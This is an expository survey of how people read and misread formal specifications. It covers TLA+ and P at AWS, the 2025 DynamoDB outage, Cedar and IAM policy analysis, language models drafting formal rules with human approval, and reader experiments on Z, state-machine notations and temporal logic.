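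There is much less evidence about people reading a specification that someone else wrote. Newcombe and colleagues recommend TLA+ specifications as documentation for new team members because the specifications are short and precise, and people can experiment on them with tools. But they don't report whether any new team member read one or understood it. They also showed no TLA+ in their paper because the unfamiliar syntax could put off potential users. When they presented TLA+ to colleagues, they called it "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" and initially avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof".

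### Learning times

Newcombe and colleagues report that engineers from entry level to principal learned TLA+ from scratch and got useful results in two to three weeks, some of them in their spare time and without help. *TLA+ at AWS*, a later account from inside the company by Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche (2023), describes a typical user as an engineer with a hard problem who learns the language alone in less than a week, writes a model and moves on, though they raise the possibility of survival bias.

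*Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) reports that as TLA+ spread beyond the first teams, many engineers struggled to learn it and become productive. Marc Brooker also co-wrote the 2014 paper. The two accounts are compatible if the early users were unusual. They chose to learn TLA+, usually because they had a problem they couldn't solve any other way, and those who gave up left no specifications to count. Neither paper gives the number of people who tried to learn it.

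Brooker and Desai think TLA+ is difficult because it looks more like mathematics than like the languages most developers use. Murat Demirbas, who taught a ten-week seminar on TLA+ at AWS, found abstraction, or deciding what to leave out, harder to teach than the notation. In *Beyond the Code* (2023) he writes that two senior engineers became productive within a couple of days, but that abstraction remained "pretty much an art". When he showed his students a model in which machines read each other's state directly, they asked why the machines didn't exchange messages, as real ones do. Demirbas wrote a version with messages, which was longer and had more states but no interesting new behaviour.

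His students were trying to compare the model with systems they knew, and the abstraction made that harder. The TCAS II reviewers had trouble with flags and internal events for a similar reason, although what programmers find familiar is messages and processes.

### P and its communicating machines

AWS has been developing P since 2019. The language is closer than TLA+ to what AWS programmers already know. Microsoft engineers had already used it for the USB drivers in Windows 8. A design in P is a set of state machines that send each other messages. In the lock example, the lock and each worker would be separate state machines. A worker would send the lock a request, wait for a "granted" message, and send "released" after editing.

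The specification can be another state machine that only observes the messages. To express *OnlyOne*, it would start in a state called Free, move to Held when it sees "granted", and return to Free when it sees "released". If it sees "granted" while in Held, it reports an error. This is longer than the one-line formula in TLA+, where a property can refer to the state of every machine at once, but a programmer can follow it without learning any logic.

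P's checker also works differently from TLC. It concentrates on sequences of events that seem likely to cause trouble and does not prove that the design is correct, according to *What is P?* by p-org, the language's maintainers. The project has since added other tools, including one for proofs.

S3 engineers used P for a major change in 2020. Until then, a program that read a file just after another program had changed it could get the old version. The team redesigned the protocols so that every read returns the latest version, and P helped eliminate several design bugs early. Brooker and Desai don't describe these bugs. p-org's *Case Studies* mentions another project, on software updates for small connected devices. The team found three bugs in the model that pointed to possible faults in the code.

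No one has measured whether P is easier to learn than TLA+. In his blog post *Getting into formal specification, and getting my team into it too*, Brooker calls P only "a little easier to pick up". He finds TLA+ nice to read, but its syntax was a real obstacle when he was starting out. AWS teams still use both languages.

The maintainers of P now offer PeasyAI, a tool that drafts P models and specifications from design documents, which would help engineers who struggle with the syntax. But p-org's *Formal Modeling and Analysis of Distributed Systems* claims that writing specifications can eliminate a large fraction of bugs before anyone runs the checker, so engineers who let an AI system write them may lose some of that benefit.

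### "How do we know the code matches?"

When AWS engineers first heard about TLA+, they usually asked how anyone knew that the code correctly implemented the verified design. Newcombe and colleagues answered, "we don't". They knew of no tool that could check the code of such large systems against a specification, or that could generate the code from the specification, as Matra's engineers had generated code for line 14 in Paris.

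They argue that the specifications helped anyway. If the design is wrong, the code is almost certainly wrong too, and a programmer concentrating on the code is unlikely to notice. The specifications also helped engineers write better assertions, which are checks that some condition holds while the program runs.

The gap between a specification and its implementation can be large in practice. In *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) recorded what several Java programs did and used TLC to check whether the specifications allowed it. They found discrepancies in every case.

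Teams that used P kept asking the same question, since customers get the code and not the design. In 2023 the P team built PObserve, which checks a system's logs against the P specification. p-org's *PObserve* explains the steps. A parser turns log lines into events, PObserve sorts the events from all the machines by time, and the specification observes them just as it would observe the messages in a model. For the lock, the log might contain:

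| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:01 | granted to worker 1 |
| 10:00:04 | released by worker 1 |
| 10:00:05 | granted to worker 2 |
| 10:00:06 | granted to worker 1 |

The specification is in the Held state when it reads the last line, so it reports an error. The engineers can use the same specification for the design, for tests and in production.

Unlike a model checker, PObserve only covers what has happened. It would not have caught the DynamoDB bug until all 35 steps had occurred, and by then the data could have been lost. Somebody also has to write the parser, and the logs have to contain the relevant events. If the machines' clocks disagree, the events could end up in the wrong order. AWS engineers have other ways to connect specifications and code, such as the reference models for S3's storage software.

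### The outage of October 2025

On 19 October 2025, clients could not open new connections to DynamoDB in AWS's Northern Virginia region for almost three hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the automation that manages DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. One program regularly produced plans for these entries, and three identical programs, called enactors, applied them. Before applying a plan, an enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the current one.

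One enactor made this check and then ran into long delays. Meanwhile, a second enactor applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones. The first enactor's check was now out of date, so it replaced the new plan with its old one. The second then deleted that plan because it was so old, which left DynamoDB's regional address empty. This is the same kind of error as checking that a lock is free and taking it in two separate steps.

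DynamoDB engineers had used TLA+ for more than ten years. According to an Amazon paper that Markus quotes on a TLA+ mailing list, they specify the core replication protocol in TLA+ and model check new features that affect it. But Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team confirmed in a conference talk that nobody had made a formal model of the DNS automation. Kazuya provides an automatically generated transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

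After the outage, the team wrote a TLA+ model from old design documents and code comments, with help from Amazon Q, an AI assistant. The model showed that the original design had been correct. The code had gradually diverged from that design in small details, so Howard concluded that a model written at the start would not necessarily have prevented the outage.

The team then had Amazon Q compare the model with the code that had been running that day. Some of the differences it listed were deliberate simplifications, such as the model's fixed queue of plans, whereas the real system keeps producing new ones. Others had led to the race. The engineers corrected the code and repeated the comparison before turning the automation back on. Such a comparison is much weaker than a proof, and Howard stressed that it still takes human judgement. Amazon Q had presented an effect of the failure as the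 first sign of trouble when the team used it to search the logs.

Demirbas also modelled the race from the public description. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) shows how easily a model can miss the race. He had ChatGPT translate another engineer's model into TLA+. The translation treated everything an enactor does as a single step, so no other enactor could interfere and the race could not occur. When Demirbas split the step into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up, TLC found the violation. A reader who didn't know how the real enactors worked would have had no reason to object to the first version.

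### Slowdowns that no rule forbids

Newcombe and colleagues also describe a kind of failure they could not find with TLA+. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests per second and normally receives 80. It pauses briefly, and a queue builds up. Clients who have waited too long send their requests again, so the server receives 160 per second and the queue keeps growing. Every request still gets an answer eventually, so a liveness property like *Served* holds, but the answers come too late to be useful.

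An engineer could specify a maximum response time instead, but the disks, networks and operating systems that AWS uses don't guarantee one, and short delays are acceptable anyway. In 2014, Newcombe and colleagues knew of no feasible way to model a real system so that a tool could predict such slowdowns.

During the 2025 outage, the system that manages the physical servers of EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines, could not renew its leases on those servers because it depends on DynamoDB to do so. By the time DynamoDB recovered, so many leases had expired that attempts to renew them timed out, and each timeout created more work. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, and took about three hours to restore all the leases.

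Brooker and Desai call such failures "metastable" because the system stays in the bad state after the original cause is gone. They consider them one of the most important causes of unavailability in cloud computing. AWS engineers increasingly study these failures through simulation, sometimes by adding probabilities to existing TLA+ and P models. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) presents the first mathematical characterisation of them and applies a design method based on that characterisation to three case studies.

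## Reference models, access policies and machine-drafted rules at Amazon

Engineers must learn a new language to use TLA+ or P. On other projects, AWS has given people something more familiar to read, such as an ordinary program, an access policy that resembles English, or a plain question about who can see a file. More recently, language models have started drafting the formal rules, and a person approves them.

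### A hash table as a specification

ShardStore, the software that S3 uses to store data on the disks of a single machine, has about 44,000 lines of Rust code. In *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021) specify ShardStore with reference models, which are much simpler programs that should give the same answers as the real components. The models are also in Rust and total 450 lines.

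One component is the index, which records where each piece of data is. The real index is a complicated structure spread across memory and disk. Its reference model is a hash table, a standard way of storing values under keys that every programmer knows. A test program generates random operations, applies each one to both versions and compares the results. A failing run might look like this:

| Operation | Reference model | ShardStore |
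|---|---|---|
| Store A under key 5 | done | done |
| Reclaim unused disk space | does nothing | moves live data and frees the rest |
| Restart | does nothing | saves its state and reloads it |
| Read key 5 | A | not found |

Reclaiming space and restarting should never change what customers have stored, so the model can omit both. An engineer who knows nothing about disk layouts can agree that a storage system should return what somebody put into it.

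The team ran tens of millions of random sequences before every deployment. It extended the models to define which recent data a crash may destroy, and used model checkers to try different timings of simultaneous operations. These checks stopped 16 issues from reaching production. One of these issues involved the random identifier that ShardStore puts at both ends of each chunk of data so that it can recognise a complete chunk. A crash destroyed the last few bytes of a chunk, and ShardStore wrote the next chunk over them. By an improbable coincidence, the new chunk's opening bytes matched the missing ones, so ShardStore treated the damaged chunk as complete, skipped the new chunk and lost it. A developer found this by running the tests before submitting the code for review.

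Two of the 16 issues were errors in the reference models, so the comparison also tested the specification. But the tools detected all 16, and Bornholt and colleagues don't report that anybody found an error by reading a model. They do describe a bug that the tests missed and a human reviewer found in the code. It affected what happens when data isn't in a cache, which was rare in the tests because the cache was so large.

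The formal methods experts first wrote the models in specialised modelling languages, then switched to Rust after talking with the engineers who would maintain them. Programmers also use the models as stand-ins for real components in other tests, which gives them a reason to keep the models up to date. Two experts worked on the project full-time for nine months, and a third joined for three months. By 2021, engineers with no formal methods background had made the latest edit to 18% of the lines in the test code. Three of them had each written more than 100 lines.

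The models leave out most disk errors and what happens when space runs out, and the team had no good way to check crashes during simultaneous operations. Even so, Brooker and Desai suggest that the most important use of formal specifications at AWS may be to provide the right answers for tests.

### A policy that lets in every band

AWS introduced Cedar, a language for access policies, in 2023. An application sends Cedar a request that names a user, an action and a resource, such as a file. Cedar allows the request only if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024).

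Imagine a web app on which a musician releases an album. The members of her band and the producer can download its tracks, except for any track under embargo. The example comes from Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*. A plausible first attempt is:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"download", resource)
when { principal.role == "band member" || principal.isProducer };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"download", resource)
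when { resource.underEmbargo };
```

Here `principal` is the user, `resource` is the track and `||` means "or". The policy looks almost like the English. But suppose Dana plays in a different band that uses the same app. Her role is also "band member", so she can download every track that isn't under embargo. The condition should be

`resource.album.band.members.contains(principal)`

which requires her to be in the band that made this album. `principal.isProducer` has the same problem, because it lets in the producer of any album. Vatsa and colleagues ran their own drafting tool on this example, with a language model as the reviewer. The tool got the band right, but the reviewer approved `principal.isProducer`. They later use this condition to show how a person could correct the result.

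A spelling mistake can also open up access. If the second policy said `resource.underEmbrago`, it would cause an error. Cedar ignores policies that cause errors, according to *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024), so the embargo would no longer apply. Cedar's validator catches such mistakes if the developer supplies a schema, which lists the kinds of users and resources and their attributes. It doesn't catch the problem with Dana, because `role` is a valid attribute.

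To find that problem, a tool needs something to compare the policy with. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents a tool that compares two versions of a policy across all possible requests. A table shows whether the new version is equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable for each kind of request. In AWS's example, a photo app lets people view public image files and photos they own. A developer splits this policy into three shorter ones, one of which forbids access to private photos. The tool reports that the new version is less permissive. A "forbid" policy overrides any policy that permits access, so owners can no longer see their own private photos.

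The result for the two versions of the band condition would be "incomparable", because only the first lets in Dana and only the second lets in a member of the right band whose role nobody has filled in. A developer who expected the second version to be stricter would learn that it isn't, but would still have to decide who should have access.

Cedar enforces the policy text directly, so nobody has to keep a separate program in line with it. Errors in Cedar itself could still cause wrong decisions. Disselkoen and colleagues therefore wrote a model of the language in Lean, a programming language that also supports machine-checked proofs. The model has 1,673 lines, compared with 15,693 for the production code in Rust. They proved, for example, that "forbid" always overrides "permit". They also run millions of random inputs through the model and the production code every day and compare the answers.

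The proofs exposed four bugs, and random testing exposed 21. In one case, the model and the Rust code gave different lengths for the same text, since a character can take up several bytes. The team eventually removed the length feature because it confused users more than it helped them. In another case, the error was in the model, which rejected a valid form of internet address.

The comparison tool also needs a correct translation from Cedar into logic. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proves that five analyses used by an AWS service never miss a violation or raise a false alarm, provided the underlying solver works correctly. A demonstration version found possible authoring mistakes in three of the eight example applications that Cedar's developers published. It flagged policies that were redundant or had no effect because another policy already covered the same requests.

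Cutler and colleagues consider Cedar policies at least as readable as those in two competing languages, but they call this judgement subjective and didn't test it on readers.

### Is this bucket public?

AWS customers control access to Amazon's own services with a different policy language called IAM. Backes and colleagues at Amazon developed Zelkova, which translates IAM policies into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. AWS uses Zelkova to warn customers about policies that make their data public. Torlak reports that it runs a billion times a day.

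Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, give an example of a policy that is short but awkward to read. A musician wants to publish some songs and lyrics from an S3 bucket, which is a container for files. The first part of her policy allows everyone to read everything. The second part denies everyone access to any file that is *not* on a list *L*. For a file *f*, the rule is

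allowed(f) = allow(f) ∧ ¬deny(f)

Since allow(f) is always true and deny(f) means *f* ∉ *L*, the policy allows exactly the files on the list. A solver can check whether the bucket is public by searching for a request from a stranger that makes the formula true. It would find one for any file on the list.

The musician wants this, but a company with payroll records in its bucket would not. Either customer can judge the answer without reading any logic, and Amazon can ask the same question about millions of buckets because most owners know whether they want strangers to see their files. The question doesn't cover other mistakes, such as a policy that lets every employee read the payroll but doesn't make it public. Zelkova's translation is sound but not complete, so customers can rely on it when it finds no public access, but some of its warnings may be wrong.

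People find it much harder to work out what a policy allows from the text alone than with the help of a summary. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers tested this on 41 graduate students and software engineers, who rated their experience with AWS as moderate. In one task, the policy had several narrow rules and one broad rule that exposed every bucket. In another, participants compared two policies that looked different but allowed the same requests. They did each task with the original text and then again with a summary from a tool called PolicySummarizer.

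| Task | Correct with policy text (of 41) | Correct with summary (of 41) |
|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy allows | 25 | 41 |
| Give an example of access outside the expected bucket | 29 | 35 |
| See that the rewrite added no access | 18 | 39 |
| See that the rewrite removed no access | 16 | 38 |

Everyone saw the summaries second, so part of the improvement could come from seeing the same policies again. The researchers estimated this effect from the second row, where six of the 12 people who had failed then succeeded. If a second look alone had also corrected half the mistakes in the first row, 33 people would have been right instead of 41. The summaries therefore probably helped, although the study used only two scenarios.

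The summaries were not in English. For the musician's policy, the summary would be

`(mp3s/A1/.*mp3)|(lyrics/A1/.*txt)`

This is a regular expression, a notation many programmers know for describing patterns of text. It matches any name that starts with `mp3s/A1/` and ends with `mp3`, or starts with `lyrics/A1/` and ends with `txt`. Participants did better with this formal notation than with the original policy, probably because it already combined the "allow" and "deny" parts.

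PolicySummarizer first computes an exact expression, which can be very long, and then has a language model shorten it. The tool measures how much the two versions overlap and returns the exact one if the overlap is too small. The researchers tested the shortening on 546 AWS policies, keeping the best of five attempts by the language model. The shortened expression matched the original exactly for 497 policies but had little or no overlap with it for 27, so the check is necessary.

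### From a document to a formal rule

Brooker and Desai expect AI assistants to make formal specifications accessible to more developers. Amazon already offers this to customers of Bedrock, its service for building applications on language models. Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks compare a model's answers with rules taken from an organisation's documents. According to *VERAFI* (2025), the checks use a language model to turn a document into structured rules. Each rule has a formal expression for the solver and a version in ordinary language, so an approver can read it without knowing logic.

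But the ordinary version can hide a problem. Suppose a staff handbook contains the sentence "Employees with more than a year of service may take parental leave." A language model might draft the rule

months > 12 → eligible

with the alternate version "If an employee has more than 12 months of service, the employee is eligible for parental leave." A chatbot then tells somebody who started three months ago that they are eligible. This doesn't contradict the rule, which covers only people with more than 12 months of service. The handbook's author probably meant that *only* those people are eligible, which would be

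months > 12 ↔ eligible

where ↔ means "if and only if". The approver sees a sentence that closely resembles the handbook and has little reason to object. Testing the rule on an employee with two years of service wouldn't help, because both formulas give the same answer. *LEANGUARD* (2026) mentions research on this kind of error, in which a wrong translation leaves the solver's verdict unchanged.

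Researchers have tried to check the translation itself. *FOL-Proof* (2026) treats a formula as faithful if it is logically equivalent to at least one admissible reading of the sentence. This test would rule out a draft with "less than 12 months". But both formulas above are arguably admissible readings, so a person would still have to choose between them.

Amazon also lets customers write rules for AI agents in English, through the Policy feature of Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. A language model translates the rules into Cedar. According to Vatsa and colleagues, AgentCore Policy analyses the draft for general faults, such as conflicts, but does not compare it with a separate, approved version of each requirement. If the English rule lets an agent issue refunds of up to $500 but the draft contains `context.amount <= 5000`, a check for general faults would miss the error,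 because the draft is valid Cedar, permits some refunds and forbids others, and conflicts with nothing. Amazon's proofs about Cedar would miss it too, because they cover the translation from Cedar into logic, not from English into Cedar.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a similar pipeline that also has a language model compare the draft with the original instructions. This comparison might catch the extra zero, but it doesn't prove that the draft matches the instructions.

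### What the approver sees

AutoCedar, the tool from the album example, has a reviewer approve the requirements in small pieces before a language model writes the policy. The reviewer can be a person or another language model. The process has four steps:

1. The model proposes a vocabulary, for example that every album has a band and every band has members. The reviewer approves or rejects each item.
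2. The model maps each sentence of the document to the requests it affects. If the document doesn't say whether a list of permitted cases is complete, the tool asks the reviewer.
3. The model writes a small Cedar condition for each requirement. The reviewer sees the condition in plain English next to the sentence it came from.
4. The tool combines the approved conditions into a floor, which is the set of requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling, which limits what it may allow. The model writes a policy, and a solver checks that floor ⊆ policy ⊆ ceiling. If the check fails, the model gets an explanation, with an example request where possible, and tries again.

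In the third step, a reviewer of the album policy might see "The producer may also download any track" next to something like "the user is a producer". The difference between "the" and "a" is easier to spot here than in a finished policy. In the parental leave example, the question in the second step would draw attention to the missing "only".

Vatsa and colleagues, who work at Stevens Institute of Technology rather than Amazon, compared AutoCedar with asking the same model to write the policy directly. They used 200 requirements with known correct policies and 316 access requests based on requirements for three real applications.

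| Result | Direct | AutoCedar |
|---|---|---|
| Policies equivalent to the correct one (of 200) | 132 | 178 |
| Requests that the drafted vocabulary could express (of 316) | 253 | 270 |
| Requests decided correctly (of 316) | 109 | 268 |

So a direct draft was wrong about a third of the time, even though the 200 requirements were more explicit than most real documents. AutoCedar failed to finish in three cases. In another 19, its policy passed every check against the approved target, but the target was wrong. In 17 of those, the target required the policy to allow something the correct policy denies. This comparison doesn't measure the accuracy of Automated Reasoning checks or AgentCore Policy, because Vatsa and colleagues tested neither.

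Reading a model's explanation of its draft may not reveal such errors. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers had language models explain 587 AWS policies and then, in a fresh session, rebuild each policy from the explanation alone. Models trained to reason step by step recreated an equivalent policy in 36.0% to 93.7% of cases, depending on the model. But the same models' explanations of the rebuilt policies were 90.7% to 96.0% similar to the original explanations on an automatic measure. An approver who read only the explanations could easily have missed that a policy had changed.

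The same models also had to predict whether a policy would allow or deny particular requests. They were right 59.1% to 67.9% of the time. Guessing would have given about 50%, since half the requests should have been allowed. These were 2025 models and newer ones may do better, but the result is a reason to be cautious about using one language model to approve another's draft.

Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet evaluated AutoCedar with people approving the pieces, so it is unclear how many of its 19 wrong targets a human reviewer would have caught. They did show 14 people excerpts from two anonymous policies, along with the requirements and a specific request, and asked which policy handled the request better. The participants chose AutoCedar's version in 82 of 98 answers. An approver has a harder job, because they see only one draft and nobody suggests which request to try. In the experiments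 by Siu and colleagues, people also tended to accept the specification they were shown.

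## Experiments with trained readers of Z, state machines and temporal logic

Since the 1990s, researchers have measured how often readers misunderstand a formal text, which nobody did on the industrial projects. The readers in these experiments are mostly students who have taken a course in the notation. The specifications are small, and each question has a known right answer.

### "If" in everyday speech and in Z

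Z is a specification language based on set theory. In *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot tested whether people who know Z still make the mistakes that psychologists had found in everyday reasoning. Their four experiments involved 120 people: 72 staff, 26 students and 22 computing professionals. The participants had used Z for an average of 4.6 years, and 110 had studied formal logic.

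In one task, a program checks a nuclear reactor's coolant using the rule

coolertemp > Maxtemp ⇒ ¬(reactor_status = Ok)

Participants had to decide what they could say about the coolant temperature before the check, given that the status after it was not Ok. They could answer that the temperature was at most *Maxtemp*, that it was above *Maxtemp*, that it was above *Mintemp*, or that they could say nothing about it.

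The right answer is "nothing", though it is tempting to answer that the coolant was too hot. Hot coolant guarantees a bad status, but the rule doesn't exclude other causes. Someone who reads "if" as "if and only if" here would also overlook the flaw in the parental leave rule that lets a chatbot promise leave to new employees.

Forty people did 16 tasks of this kind:

| Given "if p then q" and | Valid conclusion | Correct answers |
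|---|---|---|
| p | q | 98% |
| not p | none | 85% |
| not q | not p | 83% |
| q | none | 73% |

The paper's list swaps the 85% and 73% figures, but the last row is the hardest according to both the paper's discussion and its statistical model. In the worst case, 45% of a group committed that fallacy.

Half of the participants saw realistic systems like the reactor and got 90% right. The other half saw the same logical forms applied to colours and shapes and got 79% right. The second group showed signs of matching bias, a tendency to choose an answer because it repeats the terms in the rule. If the rule mentions circles, for example, "shape = circle" looks like a good answer whether or not it follows. In the other three experiments, though, the group with abstract material did better on many tasks. One of those experiments concerned statements with "some" and "all", and *Quantified reasoning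 in formal specification* reports that many everyday reasoning errors appeared there too.

Participants also tended to make the same errors. In a pilot study, every participant made the same mistake when translating a simple piece of Z into English. Vinter and colleagues point out that a team could miss such errors in peer review. Adding reviewers helps much less if they all misread a line the same way.

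Accuracy rose with years of Z experience (correlation 0.41) and with self-rated expertise (0.45). In the statistical model, novices did much worse than everyone else, but people who called themselves proficient did about as well as those who called themselves experts.

The model also shows how much the wording of a rule can matter. Suppose a missile system has the rule "if the current position is not the target, report a miss", and it reports a hit. The reader has to reason backwards to conclude that the missile is at the target. The model predicts that a novice reading a version with single-letter names has a 60% chance of success. If the rule is instead "if the report is a hit, the current position is the target", the predicted chance is 93%. The two rules are logically equivalent, so a model checker would give the same result for both. These percentages are rough, because the model explains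 only 18% of the variation in the answers.

Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, doubt that implications are such a problem. They tested 25 students in Klagenfurt who had about two months of training in Z, and 83% of the answers about single implications were right. Vinter's two groups scored 79% and 90%, so the disagreement is more about whether the error rate is acceptable than about the rate itself. The Klagenfurt students' score fell to 66% when one implication contained another.

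### What a specification leaves open

Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer's first questionnaire had 14 questions. Each gave a small specification and some input, and the students had to choose the possible results.

| What the questions tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Mathematical symbols, such as the one for replacing entries in a table | 89% |
| Implications | 79% |
| Operations that don't cover every case | 63% |

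To see why incomplete operations are difficult, consider a shelf with room for ten items and an operation that adds one. As in TLA+, the prime means "afterwards":

stock < 10 ⇒ stock′ = stock + 1

If the shelf already holds ten items, a programmer would probably say it still holds ten afterwards, because in a program a variable keeps its value unless an instruction changes it. In Z, however, the formula doesn't restrict *stock′* in this case, so the shelf could end up with ten items, three or none. The simplified TLA+ design for the two workers and the lock used the programmer's convention, so readers can't tell from the formula alone which convention applies.

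Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer think their students read the specifications as if they were programs. They recommend that writers state what an operation does in every case. With only 14 questions, a single hard one can lower the score for a whole category, and one operation of this kind did cause particular trouble. Still, these students knew the symbols well but went wrong when they had to work out what the text allowed.

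### The notation people like

After the TCAS II reviewers rejected logical symbols, Leveson's group gave them AND/OR tables instead. Zimmerman, Lundqvist and Leveson later compared such tables with other notations in *Investigating the Readability of State-Based Formal Requirements Specification Languages*. Their participants were 12 graduate students, six in aeronautics and six in computer science, who received an introduction to state machines a week beforehand.

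One part of the experiment used the conditions that put an airliner's flight management system into one of four speed modes for climbing. This is one of the conditions for Economy mode, in logic and as a table:

(request = Economy) ∧ ((phase = Takeoff) ∨ (phase = Climb))

| Condition | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Economy is requested | T | T |
| Flight phase is Takeoff | T | · |
| Flight phase is Climb | · | T |

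The students also saw an English version and a diagram of logic gates. For each notation, they answered four questions, such as whether the system could be in Economy mode in a given situation or how to change the specification to add a new mode.

Nine of the 12 students ranked the tables as most readable, and seven ranked the logic as least readable. But they generally did well on the questions in all four notations. The only clear weakness was in a logic editing task, which four students got wrong, mainly because of mismatched brackets. So the strong preference for tables came with at most a small advantage in accuracy. The tables also came first in the questionnaire and the logic came last, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison.

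In other parts of the experiment, preference and accuracy pointed in opposite directions:

| Feature | What the students preferred | How they did |
|---|---|---|
| States inside other states | All 12 found this easier to read than a flat version | Six made reading errors, without noticing, that they didn't make with the flat version |
| Internal events | Seven found the version with events more readable | Eleven couldn't edit it correctly |

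Zimmerman and colleagues don't describe the reading errors, but their example of a traffic light shows how one could happen. Green, Yellow and Red are inside a larger state called On, and a single arrow leads from On to Off. A reader checking what happens if the power goes off during Yellow might look only at the arrows leaving Yellow and wrongly conclude that nothing happens. A flat diagram would have an arrow to Off from each colour, which is manageable for three states but not for a system like TCAS II.

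The students were also divided about macros, which are named blocks of logic defined elsewhere in the specification. Only five found the version with macros more readable, but 11 found it easier to edit. According to Zimmerman and colleagues, an experiment on Z by Finney, Fenton and Fedorec found that a few separate blocks can help readers, while several nested ones may not. The TCAS II condition for leaving the Threat class depends on such nested definitions.

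Readers sometimes prefer one description because they don't understand the notation in another. When Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer's students chose between two descriptions of a store, they preferred the one with an explicit invariant, but most of them were unsure what a symbol in the other meant.

Two further experiments suggest that notation affects speed more than understanding. *Experimental Comparison of the Comprehensibility of a UML-based Formal Specification* (2007) had 41 students work with a purely textual formal specification and with one that combined formal text and diagrams. They were faster with the combined version. Liebel and Tichy (2015), in *Comparing Comprehensibility of Modelling Languages for Specifying Behavioural Requirements*, compared diagrams of message sequences with state machines that include clocks. Their 22 students understood both about equally well, but those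 with sequence diagrams answered more questions in the time allowed. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in understanding.

### Formulas about time

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues became interested in misreadings of LTL after a talk on robot planning, where the speaker's introduction to the logic contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed. For *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), they first had 90 students write questions for each other, then put the most revealing ones to a new class of 57 students and to 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL. Most of the 29 worked in formal methods.

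| Task | Errors by students | Errors by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a trace satisfies a formula | 12% | 3% |
| Translate a formula into English | 23% | 15% |
| Translate English into a formula | 47% | 28% |

The first row counts only answers that pointed to a specific misconception, while the other rows count every wrong answer. All the formulas were short, and most were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

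One of the formulas that even the researchers misread was

red → X X X red

It looks like "whenever the red light is on, it is on again three ticks later". But the formula doesn't start with G, so it only concerns the first tick. Consider this trace, in which the light stays off after tick 6:

| Tick | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | on | off | off | on | off | off | off |

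The light is on at ticks 0 and 3, so the formula holds. The "whenever" version fails because the light is on at tick 3 but not at tick 6. If the light is off at tick 0, the formula allows anything afterwards. Four researchers made a mistake with this formula, even though each saw only three of the five formulas in this part of the survey. Such a mistake is dangerous in a review because the reader believes they are approving a rule for the system's whole run when the formula restricts only its beginning.

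Some students also thought that a formula saying "whenever red is on, it is off at the next tick and on at the one after" makes the light blink forever. The light does blink forever once it comes on, but a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula. Greenman and colleagues suspect a kind of confirmation bias and suggest that asking students for one trace that satisfies the formula and one that doesn't might have prevented the error.

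Students misread the operator U ("until") in two ways. About half of the 57 wrote translations in which *red* U *blue* doesn't require the blue light ever to come on. Others believed the red light has to go off when the blue one comes on. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) uses two sentences about robots to show how English encourages this second misreading. "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination" suggests that the motor then stops, whereas "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full" doesn't mean that the robot leaves as soon as the battery is full. If an engineer writes the motor sentence as *on* U *arrived*, the formula allows the robot to keep driving after it reaches its destination.

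People made the most errors when they had to write formulas themselves. For "the red light is on in exactly one state", 12 students and two formal methods researchers wrote something like

F(red ∧ X G ¬red)

They apparently took F to pick out the first time the light is on. F can pick out any time, so the formula is also true when the light comes on at ticks 0, 2 and 4 and then stays off, because tick 4 satisfies it. A correct version is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red), which requires the light to stay off until the one tick when it is on. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption about F in a robotics paper.

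### Practice and easier questions

*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tutor that the same group built from its catalogue of misconceptions. The tutor generates multiple-choice questions in which each wrong option matches a known misconception. One question describes a vehicle whose headlight must come on, immediately or later, every time the engine is on. The right answer is G(*engine* → F *headlight*). One wrong option lacks the G and another lacks the F, so the learner's choice helps the tutor diagnose the misconception. After at least five wrong answers, the tutor explains the learner's most likely misconception in general terms.

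By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% wrong. Misplaced assumptions about "always", as in the formula with three Xs, accounted for 29% of the wrong answers. The error rate isn't a good estimate of how well people know LTL, because the tutor deliberately gives learners more of what they find difficult. A computer game, *Tempus fugit* (2026), also teaches players to read basic temporal logic, but its designers haven't yet studied how much players learn.

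Another solution is to have people judge example traces instead of reading formulas. Prasad, Austen and colleagues built a tool called PICK that starts with several candidate formulas, which can come from a language model. It finds traces that some candidates allow and others rule out, and the user decides which traces are acceptable. Participants who knew essentially no LTL needed a median of eight decisions to choose among three candidates and 13 to choose among nine. Prasad and colleagues found this method significantly better than showing people the formulas. Roy and Huang use a similar method but tested it on a simulated user. Mendoza and colleagues also have users accept or reject traces to choose between a language model's translations. On five sets of safety-critical requirements, their tool was 1.57 times as accurate as the best existing tools.

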